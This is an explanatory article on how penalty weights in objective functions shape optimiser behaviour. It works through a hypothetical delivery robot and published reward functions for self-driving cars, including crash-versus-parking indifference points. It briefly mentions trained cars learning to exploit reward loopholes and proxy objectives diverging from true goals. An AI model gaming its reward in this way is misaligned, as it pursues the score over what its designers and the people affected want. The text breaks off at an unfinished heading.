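# Cost terms in objective functions: how penalties and weights shape what an optimiser does to people

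## Objectives, cost terms and optimisers

An objective function is a rule that gives each outcome or course of action a single score. An optimiser is any process that searches for options with a high score, such as a program that plans a route or the procedure that trains a neural network. Engineers, economists and AI researchers rely on the pair because it lets people decide what should count and use a machine to compute how to get the most of it.

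An optimiser's effect on people depends heavily on whether and how its objective accounts for them. Objectives usually account for harm through a cost term, also called a penalty, which lowers the score as some measured quantity rises, such as injuries, noise or minutes of delay. The quantity is multiplied by a number called the weight, which sets how much one unit of that quantity counts against everything else in the objective.

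### A robot that chooses its speed

A delivery robot carries parcels along city pavements and chooses only its speed. At higher speeds it makes more deliveries a day, but it is also expected to injure more people, and more severely. It can also stay parked, which results in no deliveries and no injuries. The route and the crowds are the same at every speed, and the robot has the expected number of deliveries and injuries for each speed.

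Real delivery robots do hurt people, in messier circumstances. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reported that a robot in Estonia entered traffic and caused a collision with a bus. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) covers a suit against Starship Technologies by a parking attendant, who alleges that one of the company's robots knocked her to the ground in 2023. The imaginary robot is useful because turning up its single dial increases both a good effect and a bad one, though it is not a model of either real machine.

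### Utility, reward and cost

Different fields have different words for the score, which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compare in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. Decision theorists use a utility function, which scores whole outcomes, such as a full day of the robot's work, including deliveries and injuries. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, a reward function gives a number at each step, and the learner tries to raise the total. People who work on motion planning and control usually minimise a cost. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so a planner that minimises minutes of delay picks the same route as one that maximises the negative of those minutes.

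When an option's outcome is uncertain, its score is its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses an umbrella to show why the sizes of the utilities matter, and not just their order. The chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella then scores 5 and leaving it at home scores 4. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. In the same way, what the robot does can depend on how much worse its designer rates an injury than an undelivered parcel, and not just on which is rated worse.

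Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) note in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that one can define the reward for a step as the change in utility that the step brings, so that the rewards add up to the total utility. But this change may depend on everything that has happened so far. They proved that a reward can depend on the latest step alone only if the preferences behind it satisfy five axioms.

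One of the five axioms, continuity, bears directly on harm. It requires that, for any good, middling and bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as desirable as the middling one for certain. Someone who would like more deliveries, but holds that no number of them could justify any risk of an injury, violates this axiom, so no standard utility function can represent their preferences. Putting deliveries and injuries on one scale therefore means accepting some risk of injury, though possibly a very small one.

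### Benefit minus weighted cost

The simplest objective with a cost term has this form:

score = benefit − weight × measured cost

For the robot, the benefit is the number of deliveries and the measured cost is the expected number of injuries. If each delivery earns one point, the weight is the number of deliveries needed to offset one injury.

Researchers who build robots to move among pedestrians write objectives of this type, with more terms. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of the field, found a reward for arriving, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for coming uncomfortably close to people in every work it covered. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026) give their robot 1 point for reaching its goal and deduct 0.5 for hitting a person and 0.05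 for hitting an obstacle. They also deduct a small amount for passing within 20 centimetres of someone, in proportion to the intrusion. Two further terms with small weights reward progress and discourage sharp turns.

Designers choose very different weights for much the same task. In *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025), the robot gains 1 point for arriving and loses 0.25 for a collision, a penalty the paper calls a "strong negative reward". In *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026), it gains 10 for arriving and loses 20 for hitting a person. So the collision penalty is a quarter of the arrival reward in the first system, half in Van Der Meer's and double in H2INT, an eightfold range. The comparison is rough because the H2INT objective also rewards progress and penalises each time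 step. None of these numbers has a unit with meaning outside the simulator, such as money or days in hospital.

### What the optimiser compares

An optimiser uses scores only to compare options. If one speed scores 7 and another scores 6, it picks the first, as it would if the scores were 700 and 600, or −6 and −7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, never changes which act comes out best. A low score does not by itself rule out an option. If every option scores below zero, the optimiser picks the one nearest to zero.

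A cost term therefore matters only if it changes which option ranks first. Suppose the designers penalise the robot for noise, but it makes the same noise at every setting, including parked. The penalty lowers every score equally, so the choice doesn't change. A penalty that differs between options can also have no effect if the difference is too small to move the top option below the runner-up. The robot's objective does penalise injuries, but that penalty slows the robot down only if it differs enough between settings to make a slower one rank first.

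The lower places in the ranking still matter, because the runner-up becomes the choice when the top option is unavailable. For agents that act over time, the objective ranks policies, which are rules for what the agent does in each situation, such as "crawl near the school, go fast where the pavement is empty". (The delivery robot has the simplest kind, one speed for everywhere.) In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) treat each reward function as an arrow in a space with many dimensions and measure the angle between two of them, after removing differences that no policy could affect. The angle is zero exactly when the two functions put all policies in the same order, which can happen even if they look quite different on paper.

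### Proxy and true objective

The objective an optimiser receives is seldom exactly what anyone has in mind. The true objective is what the designers or the people affected want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy is the objective the optimiser gets instead. Karwowski and colleagues give the example of exam marks, which usually track a student's knowledge of a subject but can also be raised by cheating.

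*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formally models the gap between a designer's true objective and the one an agent optimises. The designer's preferences assign scores to outcomes. The agent has only an approximation of those scores, and it picks the policy with the highest expected score under that approximation. The true objective determines how good the outcome is for the designer, but the agent did not use it directly when choosing the policy.

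The "true" objective can differ from one person to another. The firm that owns the delivery robot and the people who share the pavement with it could easily disagree about the weight on injuries, and each would be right about their own objective. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and nearby residents among those with a stake in how a self-driving car behaves, and they expect the weight on each group's interests to differ between vehicles and even between settings for the same car. They found no research on how to measure whether a utility function matches the interests of the people it affects.

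How far a flawed proxy leads the agent astray depends partly on optimisation pressure, meaning how widely and effectively the optimiser searches for higher scores. A robot that tries three speeds and keeps the best applies little of it. A robot that tests every speed on every stretch of pavement at every hour applies far more. There are several ways to make this a number:

- Marklund and colleagues have the agent maximise the proxy score times a factor λ, minus a measure of how far its behaviour departs from a default that it could have chosen knowing nothing. With λ near zero the agent sticks to the default. As λ grows, the agent closes in on the top-scoring policy.
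- In one of the two methods that Karwowski and colleagues use, the agent picks actions at random but favours those with a better long-run score. More pressure means a stronger bias towards the best action.
- *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers only the candidates whose proxy scores fall in some top fraction, and then shrinks the fraction.

### Three ways people can enter an objective

An objective can protect people by including a cost term that measures harm to them, such as the delivery robot's injury term, so that less harm gives a higher score.

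An objective function can also leave out harm to people. The score is then the same whether or not anyone gets hurt, unless the injury affects something that does count. Knox and colleagues list such omissions among the common errors of reward design. For example, a robot that scores points only for deliveries will drive at whatever speed delivers the most, even if that speed endangers pedestrians.

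A cost term can also penalise the presence of people. Suppose the robot's designers, tired of delays, deduct a point for every pedestrian in its way. This term has the same form as the protective one, a weighted count with a minus sign, but it counts people rather than injuries, so anything that thins out the crowd raises the score. The robot could take an emptier street, or it could drive in a way that frightens people off the pavement. The extreme case is an agent that maximises the true objective with its sign reversed. Marklund and colleagues expect such an agent typically to do far worse by its designers than one that pursues an arbitrary goal unrelated to what they want.

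An objective can give people some protection without having a term specifically for them. The Dynamic Window Approach, a classic method for steering robots, scores candidate velocities by their clearance from obstacles and by how well they point towards the goal. Neither term distinguishes pedestrians from other obstacles, but the clearance term still favours velocities that keep the robot away from people.

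Van Der Meer and colleagues tested the method in simulated crowds, where its rate of collisions with people was 0.0%. But it stayed more than half a metre from everyone for only 79.7% of its path, the lowest of ten methods, and it ran out of time in about a third of its runs. The version of their own robot that kept the most distance, which tells people apart from other objects, stayed that far away for 90.1% of its path. Treating people as shapes cannot explain the whole difference, since another planner that also does this reached 87.7%.

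### Planning and training

The two robots in that comparison also differ in when the objective is used. The Dynamic Window robot plans towards its objective as it drives, by sampling some velocities, scoring them and taking the best. For Van Der Meer's robot, the optimiser was a training procedure that adjusted a neural network in a simulator until the network's behaviour earned high rewards. On a real floor, the network turns sensor readings into wheel commands without calculating any reward. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network trained this way pursues the objective that shaped it.

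An agent that plans is the easier case to start from, because it uses the objective directly to choose what to do. The delivery robot, for example, calculates the score of each speed and drives at the speed that scores highest.

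## How the weight on a cost changes what the optimiser chooses

The delivery robot needs some numbers before it can choose a speed. Suppose that in a month at speed v, in kilometres per hour, it makes 10v deliveries and injures 0.01v² people on average, and that its motor cannot take it past 30. At 10 km/h it makes 100 deliveries and injures one person. At 20 km/h it makes 200 deliveries and injures four, because doubling the speed quadruples the injuries. (These figures make the arithmetic easy. A real robot that hurt people this often would not stay on the pavement for long.) With one point per delivery and a weight of w on injuries, the objective is:

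score = 10v − w × 0.01v²

### The weight as an exchange rate

Each extra km/h adds 10 deliveries at any speed. It also adds about 0.02v injuries, where v is the robot's current speed, or about 0.2 at 10 km/h and 0.4 at 20 km/h. Going faster raises the score as long as 10 is more than w × 0.02v. The best speed is therefore v = 500/w, above which going faster lowers the score.

| Weight on injuries | Best speed (km/h) | Deliveries | Expected injuries | Score |
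|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 300 | 9 | 300 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 9 | 210 |
| 25 | 20 | 200 | 4 | 100 |
| 50 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 500 | 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 5 |

The weight sets how many deliveries count as much as one injury. At w = 25, the robot accepts an extra injury if and only if that brings more than 25 extra deliveries. The number of deliveries lost per injury avoided rises as the robot slows down, from about 33 between 20 and 10 km/h to about 91 between 10 and 1 km/h.

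No weight, however large, makes this robot stop completely. Injuries almost vanish near a standstill, but each extra km/h still adds 10 deliveries, so creeping along always scores a little better than stopping.

### Weights too small to matter

For weights from zero up to about 16.7, the formula gives speeds above 30 km/h, which the motor cannot reach, so the robot drives at 30 km/h. At w = 10, the injury term takes 90 points off the score, but the robot drives at the same speed as it would without the term.

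This is the simplest way for a protective term to fail. An engineer could confirm that the objective contains an injury penalty, and that the penalty lowers the score, without noticing that it doesn't change the robot's choice. To find that out, the engineer has to compare what the robot chooses with and without the penalty.

Whether a term is inactive also depends on the options available. If the company fits a motor that can reach 60 km/h and leaves the weight at 10, the best speed becomes 50 km/h. The injury term is then active for the first time, because it keeps the robot below its top speed, but expected injuries rise from 9 to 25.

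### Straight-line costs and sudden switches

Now suppose that injuries rise in proportion to speed, at 0.1v a month. The objective becomes 10v − w × 0.1v, or (10 − 0.1w) × v. The robot moves at top speed if w is below 100, because the bracket is positive, and stays still if w is above 100, because the bracket is negative. At exactly 100, every speed scores zero.

Raising the weight from 99 to 101 therefore takes the robot from 300 deliveries and three injuries a month to no deliveries and no injuries. At w = 99 the penalty subtracts 297 of the 300 points and the robot still drives at full speed, so even a very large penalty can have no effect on what the optimiser chooses.

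The switch is sudden because every extra km/h adds the same 10 deliveries and 0.1 injuries, so if the first is worth having, the thirtieth is too. With the curved cost, the first km/h causes almost no injuries and each later one adds more than the one before. At some speed the next km/h stops being worth it, and that speed shifts gradually as the weight changes. A curved benefit can have the same effect. If orders began to run out as the robot got faster, the optimiser could choose an intermediate speed even if injuries rose in a straight line.

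Control theory has standard names for these responses. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) describes them for a machine whose motors have limits. If the cost rises with the square of the motors' effort, the best effort varies smoothly with the gain from it. If there is no cost on effort, the best controller always pushes at full power in one direction or the other, which engineers call bang-bang control. If the cost is proportional to effort, as when a spacecraft burns fuel, the best controller coasts until the gain passes a threshold and then goes to full power. The robot with straight-line injuries follows this last pattern, with a threshold at w = 100.

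Learned controllers can show the same pattern. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) tested controllers on swinging a pendulum upright. With no penalty on effort, a controller limited to extreme actions solved the task faster than one that could also choose anything in between. When the objective penalised squared effort, the limited controller could not match the best behaviour and kept exerting effort after the swing-up. On a simulated four-legged runner, effort penalties made the actions less extreme but the gait only slightly more robust, and the researchers caution that naive penalties can make an agent behave worse.

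A designer who dislikes the sudden switch could penalise the square of the expected injuries. The square of 0.1v is 0.01v², so this restores the robot's original objective and its smooth response. But the weight is then no longer a fixed penalty per injury. At w = 25, the first expected injury adds 25 points to the penalty, the second adds 75, and the third adds 125. The third injury counts five times as much as the first, which would be hard to justify to the first person hurt.

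### Compromises that win at no weight

Suppose the robot can spend the month on the main street, spend it on the back streets, or stay parked.

| Option | Deliveries | Injuries | Score at w = 40 | Score at w = 50 | Score at w = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main street | 300 | 6 | 60 | 0 | −60 |
| Back streets | 140 | 3 | 20 | −10 | −40 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No weight makes the back streets the top option, even though they halve the injuries, keep nearly half the deliveries, and many people would choose them. They rank above the main street only if w is above 53.3, and above parking only if w is below 46.7.

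Plotting deliveries against injuries shows why no weight makes the back streets the best choice. At three injuries, a straight line from "parked" to "main street" passes through 150 deliveries, ten more than the back streets allow. If the back streets allowed 160, they would score highest at any weight between 46.7 and 53.3. The trade-off curve, also called the Pareto front, consists of the options that cannot be improved on one count without getting worse on the other. A weighted sum never selects an option where this curve bends inward, as it does at the back streets. When injuries rise with the square of speed, the curve bulges outward, so every speed above zero scores highest at some weight. When injuries rise in proportion to speed, the curve is a straight line, and an intermediate speed can tie for the highest score but never win outright.

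This is a general limit of adding up weighted terms, a method that *ParetoChat* (2026) credits to Zadeh in 1963. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on a method for designing structures, gives the relevant theorems. If every weight is positive, the option the optimiser chooses always lies on the trade-off curve. However, every point on the curve is guaranteed to be chosen at some weights only if the curve has no inward bends, and many engineering problems do not meet that condition.

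One alternative is to judge each option by its largest weighted loss instead of the sum. With w = 50 again, and each delivery short of 300 counted as a loss of one point, the main street loses 300 points on injuries and parking loses 300 on deliveries. The back streets lose 160 on deliveries and 150 on injuries, so their largest loss is 160 and this method chooses them. According to *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026), the method can reach every point on the trade-off curve. The paper also states that, with two terms, the option a weighted sum chooses can have a largest loss up to twice the smallest possible. Here it is 300 against 160, which is close to that limit. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) points out that each set of weights yields only one compromise, so the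 designer still has to choose the weights.

A fair defence of the weighted sum is that someone who cares only about long-run averages has no reason to want the back streets. If the operator tosses a coin each month between the main street and parking the robot, it averages 150 deliveries and three injuries a month, which is better than the back streets. This defence is weaker if customers need something delivered every month, or if six injuries in one month are worse than three in each of two months.

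### Scaling the whole objective and scaling one term

Multiplying the whole objective by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks the options, so programmers can rescale rewards when they train neural networks. Leeftink and colleagues, for example, divide every reward by a running measure of how much the totals vary, a standard step that keeps training stable. They then limit the results to between −10 and 10, which can change the ranking. A penalty that comes to 50 after the division counts as only 10, so a heavy weight on a rare disaster could lose most of its effect.

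Changing the units of one term can change the optimiser's choice, even if the weight stays the same. Suppose the weight is 25 and a software update makes the dispatch system report deliveries in dozens. The benefit falls from 10v to about 0.83v, the penalty stays the same, and the best speed drops from 20 km/h to 1.7 km/h. If the update instead reports injuries in thousands, the weight of 25 acts like a weight of 0.025 and the robot runs at its speed cap. A weight is meaningful only when both units are given, as in "25 deliveries per injury".

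### Driving policies trained across many weights

Researchers who train self-driving cars in simulation have begun to vary the weights deliberately, which shows how different weights change the behaviour of the same system. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network to control all the moving traffic in a simulated world, from lorries to pedestrians. Each road user had its own random weights on objectives such as reaching its goal, avoiding collisions and stopping at red lights, and the network received those weights as part of its input. In 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, the network learned a range of styles. Some drivers were cautious, others were likely to run red lights, and a rare few would drive against the traffic.

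Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used the same approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and examined which cars crashed. A car gained 0.25 points for each waypoint it reached. It lost C × (1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another vehicle, where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A car with C = 0.1 that crashes at 10 metres per second therefore loses 0.2 points, less than it gains from one waypoint.

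In 49% of collisions, at least one of the two cars had a collision weight below 0.1, while only about 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include such a car. The other car's weight made little difference, so a high collision weight gave a driver little protection from someone with a low one.

When the penalty weight for leaving the road was very low, cars hit the road edge more often, but at all weights above 0.25 they avoided it equally well. Sisask and colleagues suspect that a small penalty is enough because a car has little to gain from hitting the edge.

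In this study, if a car's collision weight was 0.5 or more, a collision ended its run, so it lost whatever it could still have earned in addition to the penalty set by the weight. Cars with lower weights continued after a collision.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained a network of this kind to supply varied traffic for a driving benchmark. They drew ten settings at random, including the collision weight, which ranged from 0 to 3, compared with 1 point for reaching the goal. They then took a "normal" driver with a collision weight of 3, changed one setting at a time, and tested the resulting drivers on 1,000 difficult scenarios.

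| Change to the normal driver | At-fault collisions | Mean speed (m/s) | Comfort violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 8.95 | 0.62 |
| Collision weight cut from 3 to 0.3 | 4.9% | 9.16 | 0.47 |
| Penalty for near-collisions removed | 4.8% | 9.69 | 0.23 |
| Comfort penalty removed | 3.9% | 9.79 | 5.12 |
| Speed limit halved | 3.6% | 6.72 | 4.83 |
| Lane-alignment weight cut about fiftyfold | 4.0% | 8.93 | 0.64 |

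Cutting the collision weight to a tenth raised at-fault collisions by only about a third. One likely reason is that the weight does not multiply the second part of the penalty, which is 0.1 points for each metre per second of speed. At the normal driver's average speed, the full penalty therefore falls only to about a third, from about 3.9 points to 1.2. A collision also ends the run before the car can earn its goal reward, and the separate penalty for near-collisions still applies. The increase was from about 37 collisions to 49, so chance may account for some of it.

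Cutting the lane-alignment weight fiftyfold had almost no effect. The cars were out of line with their lane 9.9% of the time, against 10.0% before. Distelzweig and colleagues think this is because the other terms already keep the cars in line. The comfort penalty had also been slowing the cars down, and their mean speed rose by nearly a tenth without it.

The aggressive driver, with a collision weight of 0.3 and a much higher speed limit, collided more often than the normal and cautious drivers. The cautious driver had the same collision weight as the normal one but a lower speed limit and a wider safety margin. It did not collide less often than the normal driver, and its ride was less comfortable because it kept braking and adjusting its distance. In one scene a cautious car waited at a junction for the whole run, and in another it reversed to make room for an aggressive car turning across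 its path.

Changing a weight can also change a trained system's behaviour gradually. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained a car whose user can set weights for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness. As they raised the speed weight from 0 to 1 in steps, the car's average speed went up. As they raised the comfort weight, it drove more slowly and smoothly. The result at each step is an average over 20 runs with random settings for the other weights, which would blur any sudden switches. The penalty for collisions is in a fixed part of the reward, so the user cannot change it with the four weights.

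In other systems, the collision weight remains an input that someone has to set. The network in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) learns under random weights and then drives with a single "careful-driver" setting. The network that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained can also switch from cautious to aggressive driving without further training if someone changes the numbers it receives.

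## The price of harm implied by an objective

A collision weight of 3 could be a severe penalty or a trivial one, depending on what else earns points, how long a trip lasts and what the car loses by waiting. Anyone who knows the whole objective can convert the weight into a figure that is meaningful outside the simulator, namely how far a car must drive per crash, on average, for driving to score higher than staying parked.

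### Finding the indifference point

The conversion uses the scores of three outcomes: a success, a failure, and doing nothing. A car can always do nothing by staying parked, whereas setting off is a gamble between success and failure. The indifference point is the probability of a crash at which parking and driving have the same expected score. Parking has the higher expected score above that probability, and driving does below it. An indifference point always exists if doing nothing scores lower than a success and higher than a failure.

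If p is the chance of success, the two options score equally when:

score of doing nothing = p × score of success + (1 − p) × score of failure

Rearranging this gives the odds:

successes per failure = (doing nothing − failure) ÷ (success − doing nothing)

The first bracket is how much worse a failure is than doing nothing, and the second is how much better a success is. The ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the points, so one can compare objectives whose points mean different things.

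Suppose a self-driving car scores 10 for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −C for a crash, and that crashes happen halfway through a trip on average. Driving and staying parked have the same expected score when the car completes C/10 trips per crash. At C = 100 that is ten trips, or 100 km, plus the 5 km driven before the crash. A car that maximises its expected score would therefore drive as long as it crashed less than about once every 105 km.

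| Crash penalty C | Completed trips per crash | Crash risk per trip | Km per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 50% | 15 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.1% | 105 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10,005 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1,000,005 |

The designer has to set C at about a million, or 100,000 times the reward for arriving, to require a million kilometres per crash. Few people would guess that number. A penalty ten times the reward gives only 105 km per crash, though it sounds strict.

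The safety standard also depends on the score for doing nothing. Suppose the designer deducts 5 points from a car that stays parked, to discourage dawdling. With the crash penalty C still at 100, the formula gives 95 ÷ 15, or about 6.3 completed trips per crash. The required distance falls from 105 km to 68 km, which loosens the standard by about a third.

An indifference point is the worst crash record at which driving still scores as well as parking. It does not predict how often the car will crash, because a car that can avoid a crash without losing time or progress will do so even if the crash penalty C is small. The indifference point matters when avoiding crashes slows the car down, and when the car drives too badly to be on the road at all. In the second case, if C is too small, the car will drive anyway because driving still scores higher than parking.

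### Nineteen papers on learned driving

Knox and colleagues used this method to examine how researchers wrote reward functions for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers, published between 2017 and 2020, in which cars learned to drive by reinforcement learning, and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten described its task completely, so they got the missing details by writing to the authors. In one task a collision appeared to be impossible, which left nine reward functions to analyse.

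They began with a comparison that needs no probabilities. One car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and another stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score. Such a function has no indifference point, because it ranks driving above parking even when a crash is certain. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by the standards of real roads.)

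Their estimates for five of the systems show how this happened:

| System | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA baseline (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout driver (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driver (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Junction driver (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The first three systems reward the car as it drives, so a car that crashes halfway keeps the points it has already gained. The CARLA baseline, published with the widely used driving simulator of that name, gives one point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage. Wrecking the car therefore loses only as many points as it gains by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. The roundabout driver loses 10 points for a collision and can regain them in about two tenths of a second at its best speed. The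 town driver loses 50 points for a collision, the same as for running out of time, while a parked car loses thousands for failing to keep up its target speed.

Only the last two systems in the table ranked parking above the crash. The junction driver gains 1 point for getting across and loses 10 for a collision. The formula gives about five crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so that is a crash every 0.11 km.

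LeTS-Drive, which drives through crowds of pedestrians, had the strictest reward of the nine. It deducts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision at v metres per second, and it accepts a crash every 1.02 km, or about 25 completed trips of 40 metres each. (The paper's appendix prints the crash score as −515.71, but its own formula gives about −2,342, which is also the value that yields 1.02 km.)

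LeTS-Drive's reward gives no points for arriving. The car loses a point every second until it arrives or reaches the 120-second time limit, so its only reason to set off is to stop losing points sooner. If the limit were 240 seconds, a parked car would lose twice as many points and the required distance would drop to 0.42 km. Someone checking the objective's safety would probably look at the collision term rather than the time limit.

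For comparison, Knox and colleagues multiplied the police-reported crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. LeTS-Drive's reward function allowed about 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate, which implies that the teenager crashes about once every 2,000 km.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to LeTS-Drive. It averaged about 5 km/h, a walking pace, and drivers do not report every bump at that speed to the police. Knox and colleagues also had to assume trip lengths and speeds where the papers gave none, though they expected other reasonable assumptions not to change the overall picture. Allowing for minor bumps could narrow the gap of 2,000, but it would not change the finding that seven functions ranked a certain crash above staying parked.

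### How the penalties came to be so low

Eight of the ten teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a car on it and watched the result. Then they adjusted the weights or the terms, and repeated this until the driving looked satisfactory.

Trial and error may explain why such lenient objectives went uncorrected. A designer who tunes a reward by watching the car corrects only the faults that appear with one learning algorithm, after a certain amount of training, on the simulator's roads. The procedure doesn't show what behaviour the finished objective would reward under other conditions. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train for longer on the final reward than they did while tuning it, which takes the car further from the conditions in which they checked it. The researchers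 accept trial and error when designers learn something about what they want from it, or when they use it to adjust temporary hints that help the car learn.

There is also a practical argument for low penalties. A car that has just begun to learn crashes often. If the crash penalty C is a million, parking is its best option until it can drive a million kilometres per crash. A learner that discovers this stays parked, gathers no more experience and never improves. On this view, a lenient penalty gets the car driving, and designers can settle the exact standard later.

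Knox and colleagues reply that the standard should not depend on how well the car currently drives. Designers can start from a policy that already drives tolerably, or fix the true weight in advance and raise the working weight towards it as the driving improves, so that the low weights are only a temporary training aid. In the example of the 10 km trip, they could begin with C at 10, move to 100 once the car averages more than 105 km per crash, and keep raising it in this way up to a million.

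The reply seems right in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it and left a demonstration to further research. It also needs a lot of driving, because a few thousand kilometres are too few to measure a rate of one crash per million kilometres. Simulators can now supply enough. At that rate, the 1.6 billion kilometres that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues simulated would include about 1,600 crashes.

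### The other checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for any reward function, including the comparison of a crash with parking and the indifference point. These two reveal definite faults, as do checks for rewards given for a way of driving instead of its results and for loopholes that a trained car has learned to exploit. The other four checks are for warning signs: an outcome that the reward leaves out, an outcome that it counts twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete published description.

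In at least 13 of the 19 papers, the objective rewarded particular driving behaviours, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or overtaking other cars. These behaviours usually go with good driving, but not always. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Counting an outcome twice can distort the price of harm. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, the objective counts damage to the car under both. It then penalises a dented bumper more heavily, relative to an injured pedestrian, than the designer intended.

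Knox and colleagues also suggest avoiding arbitrary points by expressing every term in money. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure, called the value of a statistical life, was $11.6 million in 2020. If each kilometre of driving brought a net benefit of one dollar, that benefit would offset about one death per 11.6 million km in an objective using this figure. Anyone who finds that trade-off too lax can at least see which two numbers to dispute. Other terms are harder to price, such as the penalties for breaking traffic law, which include fines, hours spent in court and sometimes prison.

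### What has followed

Later reviews suggest that driving researchers have fixed only part of this. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*, found many systems that still used a single collision penalty, set by hand. Such a penalty treats a low-speed scrape the same as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some systems used penalties that rose with speed or depended on what the car hit.

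Abouelazm and colleagues also describe a car whose way is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait, but a car that loses points for every moment without progress might crash into the obstacle, because the penalty for a long wait can exceed the penalty for a collision. The roundabout driver's reward deducts 1 point per second and 10 points for a collision, so waiting more than 10 seconds scores worse than hitting the obstacle.

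Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a collision penalty that depends on how severe the collision is and who is hit, plus a continuous penalty for risky situations, such as when little time is left before a collision. They also call for a framework for validating rewards. A year later, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) reviewed about 100 papers that used the CARLA simulator and still listed safety guarantees among the field's persistent problems.

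Other researchers have tried to measure how well a reward function matches what people want. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. A trajectory is the full course of one run, such as a drive from start to finish. A person ranks several trajectories, or gambles between them, and the reward function ranks the same ones by expected score. If neither ranking has ties, the coefficient is:

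(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) ÷ all pairs

The measure runs from 1, when the two rankings are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. The full version adjusts for ties. Calculating it requires someone's ranking of the options, but not knowledge of the true reward function.

The driving example has the same structure as an indifference test. A safe drive scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A drive with a 10% risk of a crash has an expected score of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

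An indifference point can reveal how much risk an objective tolerates when the coefficient does not. If the designer changes the crash score from −50 to −91, the risky drive scores −0.1, parking ranks above it, and the coefficient rises to a perfect 1. But the objective still ranks driving above parking at any crash risk up to 9.9%. The coefficient tests only the gambles included in the comparison, so checking for a tolerable level of risk requires a gamble close to that level. It also gives every disagreement the same weight, whether the reward function ranks a crash above parking or puts two harmless drives in the wrong order.

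Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose reward functions. They asked 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning to pick the better of two reward functions for a small grid world, in which a creature has to find food and water. All of them saw a ranking of 12 runs, presented as an expert's but generated by the researchers from the task's own performance measure. With only the reward functions and the ranking, participants chose the function that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and about half of them did no better than chance. When they also saw the coefficient, they chose correctly 93% of the time and reported less mental effort.

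That is a large improvement, but the study was small and used a toy problem. The comparison also leaves out the time an expert would need to produce the ranking. Still, the low starting figure fits the history of the driving rewards. Even practitioners often cannot tell from reading a reward function which behaviour it favours.

### What a wrong answer costs a language model

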